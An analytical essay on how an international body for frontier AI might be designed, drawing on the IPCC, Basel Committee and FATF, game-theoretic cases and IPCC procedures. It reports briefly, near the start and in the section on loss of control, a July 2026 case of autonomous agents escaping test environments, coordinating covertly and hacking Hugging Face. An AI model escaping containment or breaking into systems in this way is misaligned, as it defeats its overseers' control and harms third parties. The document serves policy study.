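# Designing an international AI body around its goal: the IPCC, Basel Committee and FATF models

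## Three goals, three organisations, and the AI body now under discussion

Since 2023 governments have debated whether advanced AI needs its own international organisation, as civil aviation, nuclear power and banking supervision have. They disagree about its goal, which could be to establish what scientists know about the risks, to agree common standards for testing and releasing AI models, or to make countries comply with such standards. In other fields, separate organisations already pursue each of these goals. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes common rules for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) presses countries to act against money laundering. Their members, procedures and budgets differ, and much of the difference comes from their goals. A designer who borrows one organisation's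 procedures to pursue another's goal will probably create a body that does neither job well.

### The September 2026 Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, put the question of a new institution to the UN's members on 21 September 2026. Their one-page statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries twenty other names. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories make three demands:

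1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
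3. UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and explore founding an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders' stated reason was that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Støre had explained his own motive a few days before the launch in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms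 companies had said they were losing control of their products.

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission backed the Call at its launch. Eleven of the 20 are European, from Germany and Spain to Iceland and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The organisers left the text open for more leaders to endorse.

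According to the same article, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. President Macron is promoting a separate Paris Call for AI Security, and Britain wants to broker an agreement during its coming G20 presidency. The American and Chinese absences matter more, because companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models, so an institution made up only of the signatories would have almost no frontier developers under its members' laws.

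Washington and Beijing hold different positions on international oversight of AI. The Center on International Cooperation reported that Michael Kratsios, science adviser at the White House, told a Security Council briefing two days after the launch that talks among countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance". China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Both countries were among the 29 signatories of the Bletchley declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, agreeing that AI should be safe and "human-centric", according to Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The declaration created no institution. Great powers may agree more readily to principles than to a body with powers, but the United States has also changed administrations since then.

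In Norway, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quoted the professor Morten Goodwin saying that the Call has no real power. This accurately describes the text, which obliges nobody to do anything. Its boldest request is only to "explore" an institution.

It has had some effect on the agenda, however. On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call, though Finland is not a neutral judge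 of that. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

### Several jobs in one sentence

The proposed institution would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states". Each verb implies a different organisation.

The members of a standard-setting body agree common rules, which each member then puts into its own law or practice. The body needs the officials who will apply those rules, but few other people.

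Verification means that someone other than the party making a commitment checks whether it is kept. A company's own test results do not count, however careful the company is. The signatories did not say whose commitments the institution would check. They might be a developer's commitments about a model, which would require engineers with access to that model, or a government's commitments to regulate its developers, which would require people who can read statutes and question regulators. The signatories also wrote "enable", so the institution might only arrange for others to do the checking.

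Convening states depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers an agreed response. Some governments have agreed on an example of such an ability. The British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union accepted that severe risks could arise if a model meaningfully helped "non-state actors" to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The United States was among them, but China was not. To turn this into a working threshold, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and choose a test that measures it. Governments then have to believe the result. Securing that trust is the job of an assessment body, which reviews existing research and reports what scientists know without telling governments what to do. To support a threshold, it would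 have to do this in days or weeks.

Some of the people who could run such tests already work at AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Some of these institutes now use "security" in their names. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), governments described the institutes' work as research, testing and guidance. That description does not include the power to stop a company from releasing a model. The "mandatory" testing that the Call demands would therefore depend on national law, even though its signatories addressed the demand to companies.

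Guterres's proposal in Bridgetown mixes goals in the same way. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it includes common approaches to testing, standards, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country put the measures into practice. That support is a further goal, and it is important to many of the governments whose votes a UN body would need. By Guterres's count, 111 of the countries that took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before joined any discussion of AI. Sharing technology is not the main job of the IPCC, the Basel Committee or the FATF, so a designer who gives it priority will need other models as well.

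Microsoft came to the same separation of jobs by studying older institutions. Its *Global Governance* (2024) drew on people who had studied or worked in six of them, including the IPCC, the FATF and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Microsoft concluded that asking which institution AI should copy was less useful than asking which functions AI governance needs, and it named four: managing the gravest risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus and widening access to resources. Microsoft sells AI and would be subject to whatever governments create, but the distinction does not depend on its interests. The harder task is still to assign these functions to organisations, because an organisation that takes on two usually has to serve both with the same members and the same way of making decisions.

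### How governments bind themselves

Every design is constrained by state consent, the principle that international law, with few exceptions, binds a government only to rules it has accepted. Governments formally accept rules through treaties. They negotiate and sign a text, many must then get their parliaments to approve it, and from then on breaking it violates international law. This process is slow, and no state has to join. Microsoft argued that treaty commitments were more achievable at the end of the Second World War, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, than they are today.

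The alternative is soft law, which consists of internationally agreed rules that are not legally binding. Regulators can often agree such rules without waiting for a parliament. A soft rule can also become binding later, when a country writes it into its own statutes and its courts begin to apply it. The IPCC, the Basel Committee and the FATF all work without a founding treaty of their own, which is one reason people who doubt that an AI treaty is possible keep citing them as models.

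All three also decide by consensus, meaning that a text passes when no member formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, since a delegation that dislikes a sentence can let it through by keeping quiet. A determined objector still has a great deal of power, and drafters who expect an objection tend to soften the sentence beforehand.

A permanent staff, called the secretariat, does the work between meetings. Its size is a good indication of whether a body can investigate anything itself or only process what members send in. In peer review of states, experts from other member countries examine one country's performance. This has little in common with the journal peer review that scientists know, because the examiners are mostly officials, and the country under examination may send its own officials to examine their countries the next year.

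### The three organisations

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, when warnings about greenhouse gases had reached heads of government, who needed an account of the evidence that they could all accept before they negotiated. The IPCC has 195 member governments and assesses published research rather than doing its own. Hundreds of scientists, whom it does not pay, review the literature in cycles of roughly five to seven years, and government delegates then approve the summaries line by line. The same governments decide whether to act on the reports, chiefly in negotiations under the UN's 1992 climate treaty.

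The Basel Committee grew out of the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt. West German authorities closed the bank in the middle of a trading day in June 1974, after other banks had paid it in Deutsche marks but before they had received their dollars in New York. By the end of that year, the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, had set up the committee to close gaps in supervision between countries. It now has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions, and its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its main product is a set of minimum standards, above all for how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The standards are soft law, which national authorities turn into rules that banks must meet.

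Leaders of the G7 countries created the FATF at their Paris summit in 1989, at first to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through banks. They and other governments later added the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation to its work. It has about forty members, nearly all of them countries, and a secretariat at the headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris. It also writes standards, the forty Recommendations, but it is set apart by how it gets countries to apply them. It judges each country's compliance through peer review of states, and it publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses on a grey list and a more severe black list. Foreign banks and governments then ask more questions about payments from a listed country or refuse them. This is outsourced enforcement, in which one body judges and publishes compliance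 and others impose the penalties for failing. Most countries that have appeared on the lists are not FATF members. They have generally committed themselves to the standards through regional bodies, but they have no vote in the meeting that lists them, so they have consented to the process only in a very loose sense.

### What a designer has to decide

The goal comes first because it narrows the remaining choices. If governments want an account of AI risk that nobody can later dismiss as someone else's science, they need to include those likely to dismiss it, which argues for admitting every state. If they want common standards, a smaller group of regulators is more suitable, but for frontier AI it would need to include the United States and China, or its rules would miss most developers. If they want compliance, the members have to control something that others cannot easily do without, such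 as access to a large market.

Membership affects how the decision rule works in practice. Consensus is easier to reach among 28 banking jurisdictions, whose officials know one another and meet regularly, than among 195 governments. A body that has to convene states soon after an alarming test result could not wait for either group to agree, so governments would have to decide in advance who has the authority to call the meeting alone.

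The staff and money the body needs depend on whether it reviews published research or tests AI models. Volunteers and a small secretariat can review research. Testing frontier models takes computing power, secure premises and engineers whom AI companies would also like to hire, and whoever pays for these will be tempted to influence the results. Testing also has to be quick, because a verdict on a single model loses most of its value once the developer has released that model, whereas a report on the state of the science can take years.

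The three organisations differ in what happens when a state ignores their output. The IPCC has no way to respond and does not claim to have one. The Basel Committee publishes assessments of how faithfully members have applied its standards, and leaves them to explain the gaps to each other and to the markets. If a country ignores the FATF, its banks may have trouble moving money abroad. Neither the Call nor Guterres's list of proposals specifies any consequence for a government that lets its developers skip the tests.

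## Working out which problem the body has to solve

Whether an AI body needs to penalize governments that ignore it depends on why those governments would otherwise fail to act together. They may disagree about the facts, such as whether a danger exists. They may all want a common rule but prefer different ones. Or they may agree on a rule that each would gain by breaking if the others kept it.

Three small cases show how to tell them apart. Each involves two states, and all the numbers are invented.

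### Disagreement about facts

Suppose a precaution costs a state 2 and prevents a harm of 20. The state will take the precaution if it puts the risk of harm above 10%, because its expected loss without the precaution is then more than 2. A state that puts the risk at 5% expects a loss of 1 and does nothing, while a state that puts it at 30% expects a loss of 6 and takes the precaution.

An institution that moved both estimates to the same side of 10% would end the dispute without any rule or penalty. The states would not have to agree on a number, since estimates of 12% and 30% lead to the same decision.

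A designer can check whether a real dispute is of this kind by asking whether the two governments would still disagree if they accepted the same estimate. If the precaution cost the first state 8, perhaps because it had more AI companies to hold back, it would act only if its estimate were above 40%. It would then refuse even after accepting its neighbour's 30%, and more science would not help. Governments also have a reason to hide that they object to the cost, and they can always do so by claiming to doubt the evidence.

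*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) describes a trade dispute in which answering the scientific question was not enough to settle the questions about motives and monitoring. European governments restricted imports of American beef from hormone-treated cattle, and outsiders could not tell whether the governments were protecting consumers' health or farmers' profits. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled that the hormones posed no health threat. Labels would then have let shoppers decide for themselves whether to buy the beef, but worries about how to monitor the labels stood in the way.

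The invented case also assumes that a precaution protects only the state that pays for it. Suppose instead that both states agree that the risk is 15%, and that each state's precaution removes half of the risk to both. A state acting alone would pay 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1.5, so it does not act. If both acted, each would pay 2 to avoid an expected loss of 3. Although the states agree about the risk, each would prefer the other to take the precaution.

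### Agreement on a common rule

In the second case, each state has its own safety test for AI models. If both use the same test, companies need to run it only once and each regulator can rely on the other's results. If they use different tests, neither gets any benefit. State A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's test** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
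| **A uses B's test** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once the states have settled on either test, neither wants to leave, because leaving would cut its payoff from 2 or 3 to nothing. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, called this kind of problem coordination and argued that a convention can solve it. Stein counts a rule as self-enforcing only if leaving it immediately makes a state worse off through its own act, without anyone retaliating. Such a rule needs no inspectors. Stein's examples include international radio and air traffic conventions.

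Reaching the rule is harder. If the two states had to choose without talking, the balanced strategy would be for each to insist on its own test 60% of the time. They would then choose the same test only 48% of the time and average a payoff of 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get by accepting the other's test. A forum where they can talk therefore helps both, even if it has no powers.

States may also bargain for a long time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that the prospect of a lasting agreement gives states a reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose the chosen test will stay in force for ten years. A state that gives way immediately gets 2 a year, or 20 in total. If it holds out for a year, it gets nothing that year, then 3 a year if its rival yields (27 in total) or 2 a year if it has to give way after all (18 in total).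 Holding out is worthwhile if the state thinks its rival has more than about a 22% chance of yielding. Under a three-year agreement, holding out would gain it nothing even if the rival were certain to yield. This is a reason to give AI testing standards an early expiry date, separate from how quickly the tests go out of date.

### A rule that each state gains by breaking

In the third case, both states have promised to limit a risky activity:

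| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state gets 1 more by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had cheated. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Stein called the arrangements that solve it collaboration, and argued that they need ways to monitor cheating and make sure that members comply. Two examples were nuclear arms control and an agreement to share out the world coffee market.

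A penalty will deter both states from cheating if the probability of detection times the penalty is greater than 1, the gain from cheating. The penalty has to exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of violations, and 10 if they catch only one in ten. Better inspection can partly make up for weak penalties, but if the heaviest penalty members would impose is 3, inspectors have to catch more than a third of violations. In practice, the penalty is seldom a fine. It may be lost trade or difficulty moving money through foreign banks.

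States that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish a cheat by ceasing to comply themselves. If the partner notices at once and never complies again, the cheat gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Koremenos and colleagues measure the difficulty of enforcement by how much a state must value the future for such a threat to work. In this case, a state will comply as long as it values next year's payoff at more than half of this year's. If the lone cheat's payoff were 8 instead of 4, the threshold would rise to five-sixths. If a single act of cheating could gain so much that the victim lost the means to retaliate, the threat would fail however much the state valued the future. Some people expect advanced AI to give its first owner a decisive advantage of this kind.

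Researchers who followed Stein often argued about whether a given issue was one of coordination or of the prisoner's dilemma. Fearon rejected this choice because in nearly every attempt at cooperation, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. Koremenos and colleagues agree that most issues involve both problems but point out that their relative importance varies. If a first strike could paralyse an opponent, enforcing an arms limit matters far more than the exact numbers each side may keep. When the G7 countries coordinate their economic policies, the hard part is deciding who makes which concessions. A designer should therefore identify the main problem but expect to face the others too.

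### From the problem to the design

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* connects such problems to the features of an organisation through sixteen conjectures. Koremenos and colleagues call them conjectures because they reasoned from earlier game-theoretic work without formally deriving each one. Each describes how one difficulty affects one feature when everything else is held constant.

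| Difficulty | Design that states should tend to choose |
|---|---|
| Nobody is sure of the facts | Gather information centrally, let each state block more decisions, make terms easier to revise |
| States prefer different agreements | Admit more members, bring in more issues to trade, make terms easier to revise |
| States gain a lot by cheating | Restrict membership, centralise monitoring or judgement, link the rule to other issues |
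| States cannot see what others are doing | Gather information about behaviour centrally |
| States do not know what others really want | Restrict membership through entry conditions that only a sincere state would accept |
| Many states are involved | Centralise more, let each state block less, revise less often, cover more issues |
| Some states contribute much more than others | Give the larger contributors more control |

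How large the membership should be depends on the problem. When states are tempted to cheat, a small club can limit the benefits of cooperation to members and withhold them from cheats. When states disagree over terms, a larger membership gives them more ways to balance one country's loss against another's gain. With technical standards, everyone benefits if more countries join, so there is little reason to keep any out. By that logic the Basel Committee should be open to all, but its membership is limited. This may be because governments are also tempted to cheat on bank capital rules, by applying them loosely to favour their own banks.

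A body can be centralised without having power over its members. In the mildest form, it only collects information. Koremenos and colleagues cite the 1998 bribery convention sponsored by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, under which national courts punish companies that bribe foreign officials and a central inspection system checks that governments police their own firms. An AI body could similarly examine how governments supervise developers, without examining any models itself. Where members have to impose the penalties themselves, the arrangement will last only if punishing cheats is in their interest.

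Some of the conjectures conflict. When governments are strongly tempted to cheat and also disagree over terms, one conjecture favors a small membership and another a large one. Koremenos and colleagues suggest handling one of the problems another way, for instance by keeping membership small and settling the dispute through concessions on other issues. The IPCC shows a similar conflict over control. Because nearly every government is a member, each should have little power to block a text, but uncertainty about the facts makes governments want that power, and the consensus rule gives it to them. The conjectures are therefore more useful for identifying the pressures on a design than for producing one.

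### Whether compliance needs punishment

The calculation in the third case suggests that governments keep promises only when someone watches and threatens them. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, instead assume that states generally tend to do what they have agreed, and believe that most practitioners share this assumption. They argue that officials have too little time to reassess whether each rule is worth following, so they follow the established one. A government also need not sign a treaty that does not suit it, and negotiations adapt the text to its interests and may change how it sees those interests.

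Chayes and Chayes argue that when a state does fall short of its treaty obligations, it has often not decided to cheat. The treaty may be ambiguous, the government may lack the staff and money to carry it out, or economic and social changes may have overtaken it. Sanctions are a poor answer to such failures, and are expensive and hard to organise. Technical help, better procedures for settling disputes, and openness about what each state is doing should work better.

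Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove the assumption by calculating a rate of compliance. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but deny that this shows punishment is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts that reduced rehearsals by 75% have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district without cuts, and counts few mistakes in either. She concludes that the cuts did no damage, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating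 one they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and promise to cut them, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariffs again. A 5% cut needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but in general the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits as an agreement becomes more demanding, so deeper agreements need heavier punishment.

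In a footnote, Chayes and Chayes mention a case that fits this criticism well. Members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

In a later review of research on treaty violation, Simmons found that scholars had grown less interested in which school they belonged to. Selection remained a problem because governments choose which treaties to join, and the statistical methods for dealing with this are still highly imperfect. On this evidence, Downs and colleagues have the better argument about demanding rules, while Chayes and Chayes are persuasive about why governments fall short of modest ones. A body whose standards describe what careful AI developers already do could probably manage with advice and openness, but its good record would give governments almost no evidence of whether a demanding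 limit would hold without penalties.

### Four matters for an AI body

Loss of control means that an AI system acts beyond anyone's ability to direct or stop it. Governments' disagreements about it are, first of all, about facts. They can all study the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, but they still do not agree on how likely something worse is. Estimating that likelihood is a job for an assessment body that imposes no penalties. The main obstacle is that AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and both they and their home governments may have reasons to keep it private. Even governments that agreed about the risk might not act, because the harm could cross borders and each might wait for another to pay for the precaution.

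Agreeing on evaluation methods is mostly a coordination problem. Regulators want results that they can accept from one another, and developers would rather not run several versions of the same test. Each government will still prefer methods that its own AI safety institute designed and that its own companies find easy to pass. Governments therefore need a place to bargain and a way to revise their agreements. They will need inspectors only once a test result can stop a company from releasing a model. The problem would then become one of temptation, because a government could adopt the common test but make little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

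Incident reporting divides in a similar way. Agreeing on a common form and a common definition of a serious incident is a coordination problem. Filing the reports gives countries a reason to free-ride, because a country that reports a failure bears the embarrassment and may expose a weakness, while all the others learn from it. Withholding is also difficult to detect, because a country that files no reports may have had no incidents, or may have no one able to recognise them. In the latter case, it needs help of the kind that Chayes and Chayes recommend.

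Dai points out that organisations differ greatly in how they gather such information. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty organisation sends its own inspectors. Koremenos and colleagues describe a cheaper method used by the International Coffee Organization, which collected reports from importing countries on how much coffee the exporters had shipped. The exporters had a reason to understate their sales, but the importers could see the cargo. An AI body could likewise take reports from both the victims of an incident and the developer, which in the July case would have meant Hugging Face and OpenAI.

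The temptation to cheat is greatest with limits on dangerous training. A developer that ignored the limit while its rivals kept to it could gain a long lead, and its government might share the advantage. If that lead were worth 50 in the units of the third case, and inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of discovering the training, the penalty would have to exceed 500 to deter it. Governments would first have to bargain over where to set the limit, and the limit would favour whoever was ahead when it took effect. They could avoid the difficulty by choosing a limit that no company wanted to cross, but although every company would then comply, the rule would not change what any of them did.

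The temptation to cheat depends partly on how large governments believe the risk is. Suppose that cheating in the third case means training a model that might do a harm of 20 to the state that trains it. A state that puts the risk at 30% expects to lose 6, which reduces the lone cheat's payoff from 4 to −2, so it has no incentive to cheat. A state that puts the risk at 5% expects to lose 1, which leaves it with 3, the same as it would get by complying. If its estimate is any lower, it does better by cheating. Convincing evidence of the risk can therefore partly replace a penalty, but only when the harm would fall on the state that cheats.

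### How researchers sorted the proposals in 2023

Scholars were classifying possible AI institutions three years before the leaders' Call. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions they could serve. Four concern science and technology: researching AI safety, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four are setting safety standards, helping countries to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. The team included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Duncan Snidal, who had co-written *The Rational Design of International Institutions*.

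They then combined the functions into four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities, on the model of the IPCC.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents were the civil aviation and nuclear energy agencies and the FATF.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, much as Gavi does with vaccines.
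- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together around shared computing power and models, like the physics laboratory CERN.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models. Their list separates tasks that Ho and colleagues had placed in one organisation, such as coordinating regulation and enforcing restrictions. It also includes a model for stabilisation and emergency response, which is the nearest match to the convening role in the Call and is not covered by any of the eight functions in the earlier paper. Maas and Villalobos also warned that governments had alternatives to creating a new institution, such as extending existing organisations or relying on the influence of large countries' domestic laws abroad. They added that wider trends in diplomacy were pushing governments away from founding new bodies.

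The review also collected objections to copying the IPCC. That panel followed nearly two decades of international climate assessments, whereas the study of some AI risks was young and contested. Climate scientists also had rich data, while researchers on digital technology often depended on companies for access to data.

These classifications show what a body would do, but they are less helpful for explaining why governments would cooperate, because one function can involve quite different problems. "Setting safety standards" covers both a common format for test results, which governments would follow without supervision, and a limit on training, which some of them would be tempted to break. The proposed Governance Organization would have handled both. Whether or not a single body can do that well, its designers would have to plan for the two kinds of standard differently.

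### Power and inherited forms

This reasoning assumes that governments create institutions to solve shared problems, which many scholars doubt. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) questions the habit of explaining informal bodies by their benefits over formal ones. Realists, who treat power as the main force in world politics, hold that institutions do little more than express the wishes of the strongest states. Others stress that governments reuse existing organisations, however badly these fit the new task.

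Nuclear history gives the sceptics some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One contrasts the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to this account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The treaty became possible only after each superpower had become vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain by stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The danger of nuclear weapons was plain in both 1946 and 1968, so it cannot alone explain why the plan failed and the treaty succeeded.

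Koremenos and colleagues reply that the realists exaggerate an important point. Governments would not fight so hard over how institutions are designed if the design made no difference. Institutions can also outlast the balance of power that produced them. Germany and Japan, for example, still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Governments do inherit organisations, but they choose which ones to use. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious home for rules on patents, but the countries that produce most patents moved the subject to the WTO, which had better means of enforcement. Koremenos and colleagues concede that states sometimes misjudge their situation and that many attempts at design fail.

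The patent example supports their critics almost as well. Better enforcement explains why the patent-producing countries preferred the WTO, but their economic weight let them move the subject there, and the WTO solved the problem as they saw it. A designer should therefore diagnose the problem separately from the viewpoint of each government whose absence would ruin the body, starting with the United States and China. A training limit set at the level of today's best models would preserve any lead American companies held when it took effect. American officials might still see it as a neutral safety measure, but Chinese officials would have reason to see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, however good the inspections were.

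## Running a scientific assessment: how the IPCC works

Governments can settle a dispute about facts without rules or penalties if they come to accept the same evidence. On climate change, they try to reach that agreement through the IPCC. Its procedure is slow and explains most of the panel's strengths and weaknesses.

### From outline to accepted report

A cycle starts with a scoping meeting to draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's bureau (the scientists whom governments elect to lead the work) nominate the participants. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the full panel of governments then decides whether to have the report and settles its scope, schedule and budget before the writing begins.

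A full assessment has three volumes, each from its own working group. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers impacts and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mainly means cutting emissions. A synthesis report then draws the volumes together.

Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, but the bureau of each working group chooses them and may add experts whom nobody nominated. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and genders, and a mix of newcomers and veterans. A government therefore cannot keep its country's scientists out by refusing to nominate them. The United States nominated nobody for the seventh assessment, now under way, but Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American exit counted 55 authors from US institutions.

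The sixth assessment had 234 authors in Working Group I, 270 in Working Group II and 278 in Working Group III. They sent their first draft to any expert who registered to comment. The second draft went to experts and governments at the same time, with a first version of the summary for policymakers. Governments then commented once more in writing, on the summary alone. A fact sheet by the IPCC (2024) counts the comments:

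| Stage | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Synthesis report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft (experts) | 23,462 | 16,348 | 21,703 | – |
| Second draft (experts and governments) | 51,387 | 40,293 | 32,555 | 6,841 |
| Final round (governments) | 3,158 | 5,777 | 4,954 | – |
| All stages | 78,007 | 62,418 | 59,212 | 6,841 |

Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes both comments and answers once the report is out. The three volumes required nearly 240 answers per author. Each chapter normally also has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have properly considered serious criticisms.

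Delegates and authors then meet to approve the summary line by line. One author wrote in ECO Magazine that their session was scheduled for five days, plus a reserve day that participants often need. When governments found the language unclear, the author had to suggest other wording that still matched the chapters. Authors can therefore resist a sentence that their evidence does not support. They have a much weaker case when a delegation wants a true sentence removed, because removing it does not make the summary contradict the chapters.

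Finally, governments accept the full report. According to a second IPCC fact sheet (2024), this means that they regard the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not discussed them line by line. The cover must state that they have not approved the text in detail. If the approved summary no longer matches a chapter, the authors adjust the chapter. Changing a chapter to fit its summary looks backwards for a scientific document, and it is tolerable only because authors were present when the summary changed.

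The sixth cycle ran from October 2015 to July 2023, according to the climate news site CarbonCopy. Its main volumes came out between August 2021 and April 2022, and the synthesis in March 2023. The first volume covered only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021, so its newest evidence was six months old on publication. Six months of research rarely changes the main findings of climate science, but AI companies can release several new models in that time.

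### Staff and money

The secretariat in Geneva has little more than a dozen staff. Each working group also has a technical support unit, usually in the home countries of its two co-chairs.

The IPCC receives little money. The United States has given about $67 million since the IPCC began, around 30% of all voluntary contributions, according to Carbon Brief. That implies total voluntary contributions of about $220 million, or roughly $6 million a year.

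The IPCC can manage on this because it does not pay its authors. Their universities and institutes keep paying their salaries, and their governments usually cover their travel, while the IPCC pays the travel of scientists from developing countries. If the sixth assessment's 782 authors each gave only four months' work over the cycle, they donated about 260 years of labour. An unpaid author is also hard to portray as someone's employee, and no donor can threaten an author's salary by cutting off the IPCC's funding. But the panel depends on people whose employers can spare them, which favours well-funded universities in rich countries.

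### Confidence and likelihood

Authors have to use fixed terms, which the IPCC calls calibrated language, to state how sure they are. There are two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree. Likelihood expresses a probability, and authors use it only when they can estimate one. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

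The sixth assessment used both scales for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, meaning no more than a one-in-ten chance that the true figure lay outside it. The assessment gave the lower limit high confidence but the upper one only medium confidence, because the evidence against very high values was weaker. A government planning for the worst case should therefore treat 5°C as the less certain limit.

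Readers do not always interpret the IPCC's probability terms as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports. Many read "very likely" as a probability well below 90%. Their estimates came closer to the official meaning when the number appeared beside the word, an improvement any new assessment body could easily adopt from the start.

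### Why nearly every government belongs

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003) examines why some scientific advice affects decisions and much of it does not. It concludes that the advice's intended users have to find it credible, relevant and legitimate. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. It is relevant, or "salient" in the paper's terms, if it deals with choices that decision-makers face. It is legitimate if those affected believe that its producers were unbiased and treated opposing views and interests fairly. Improving advice on one of these tests can make it worse on another.

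The IPCC accepts delay and clumsy prose in order to have governments agree to the text of its reports. If twenty leading climate scientists wrote a report in a year without governments, it might be as accurate and much easier to read. But India or Saudi Arabia could dismiss it as the opinion of foreign institutes, and nobody could answer that their own delegates had agreed to the text. For the same reason, the IPCC is open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, however little some of them contribute to the science.

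Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, made the same claim at a UN summit in 2009, telling leaders that their governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter that quotes the speech, argues, however, that governments' efforts to take ownership of reports may in some cases leave the reports irrelevant to policy. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the IPCC then trades relevance for legitimacy.

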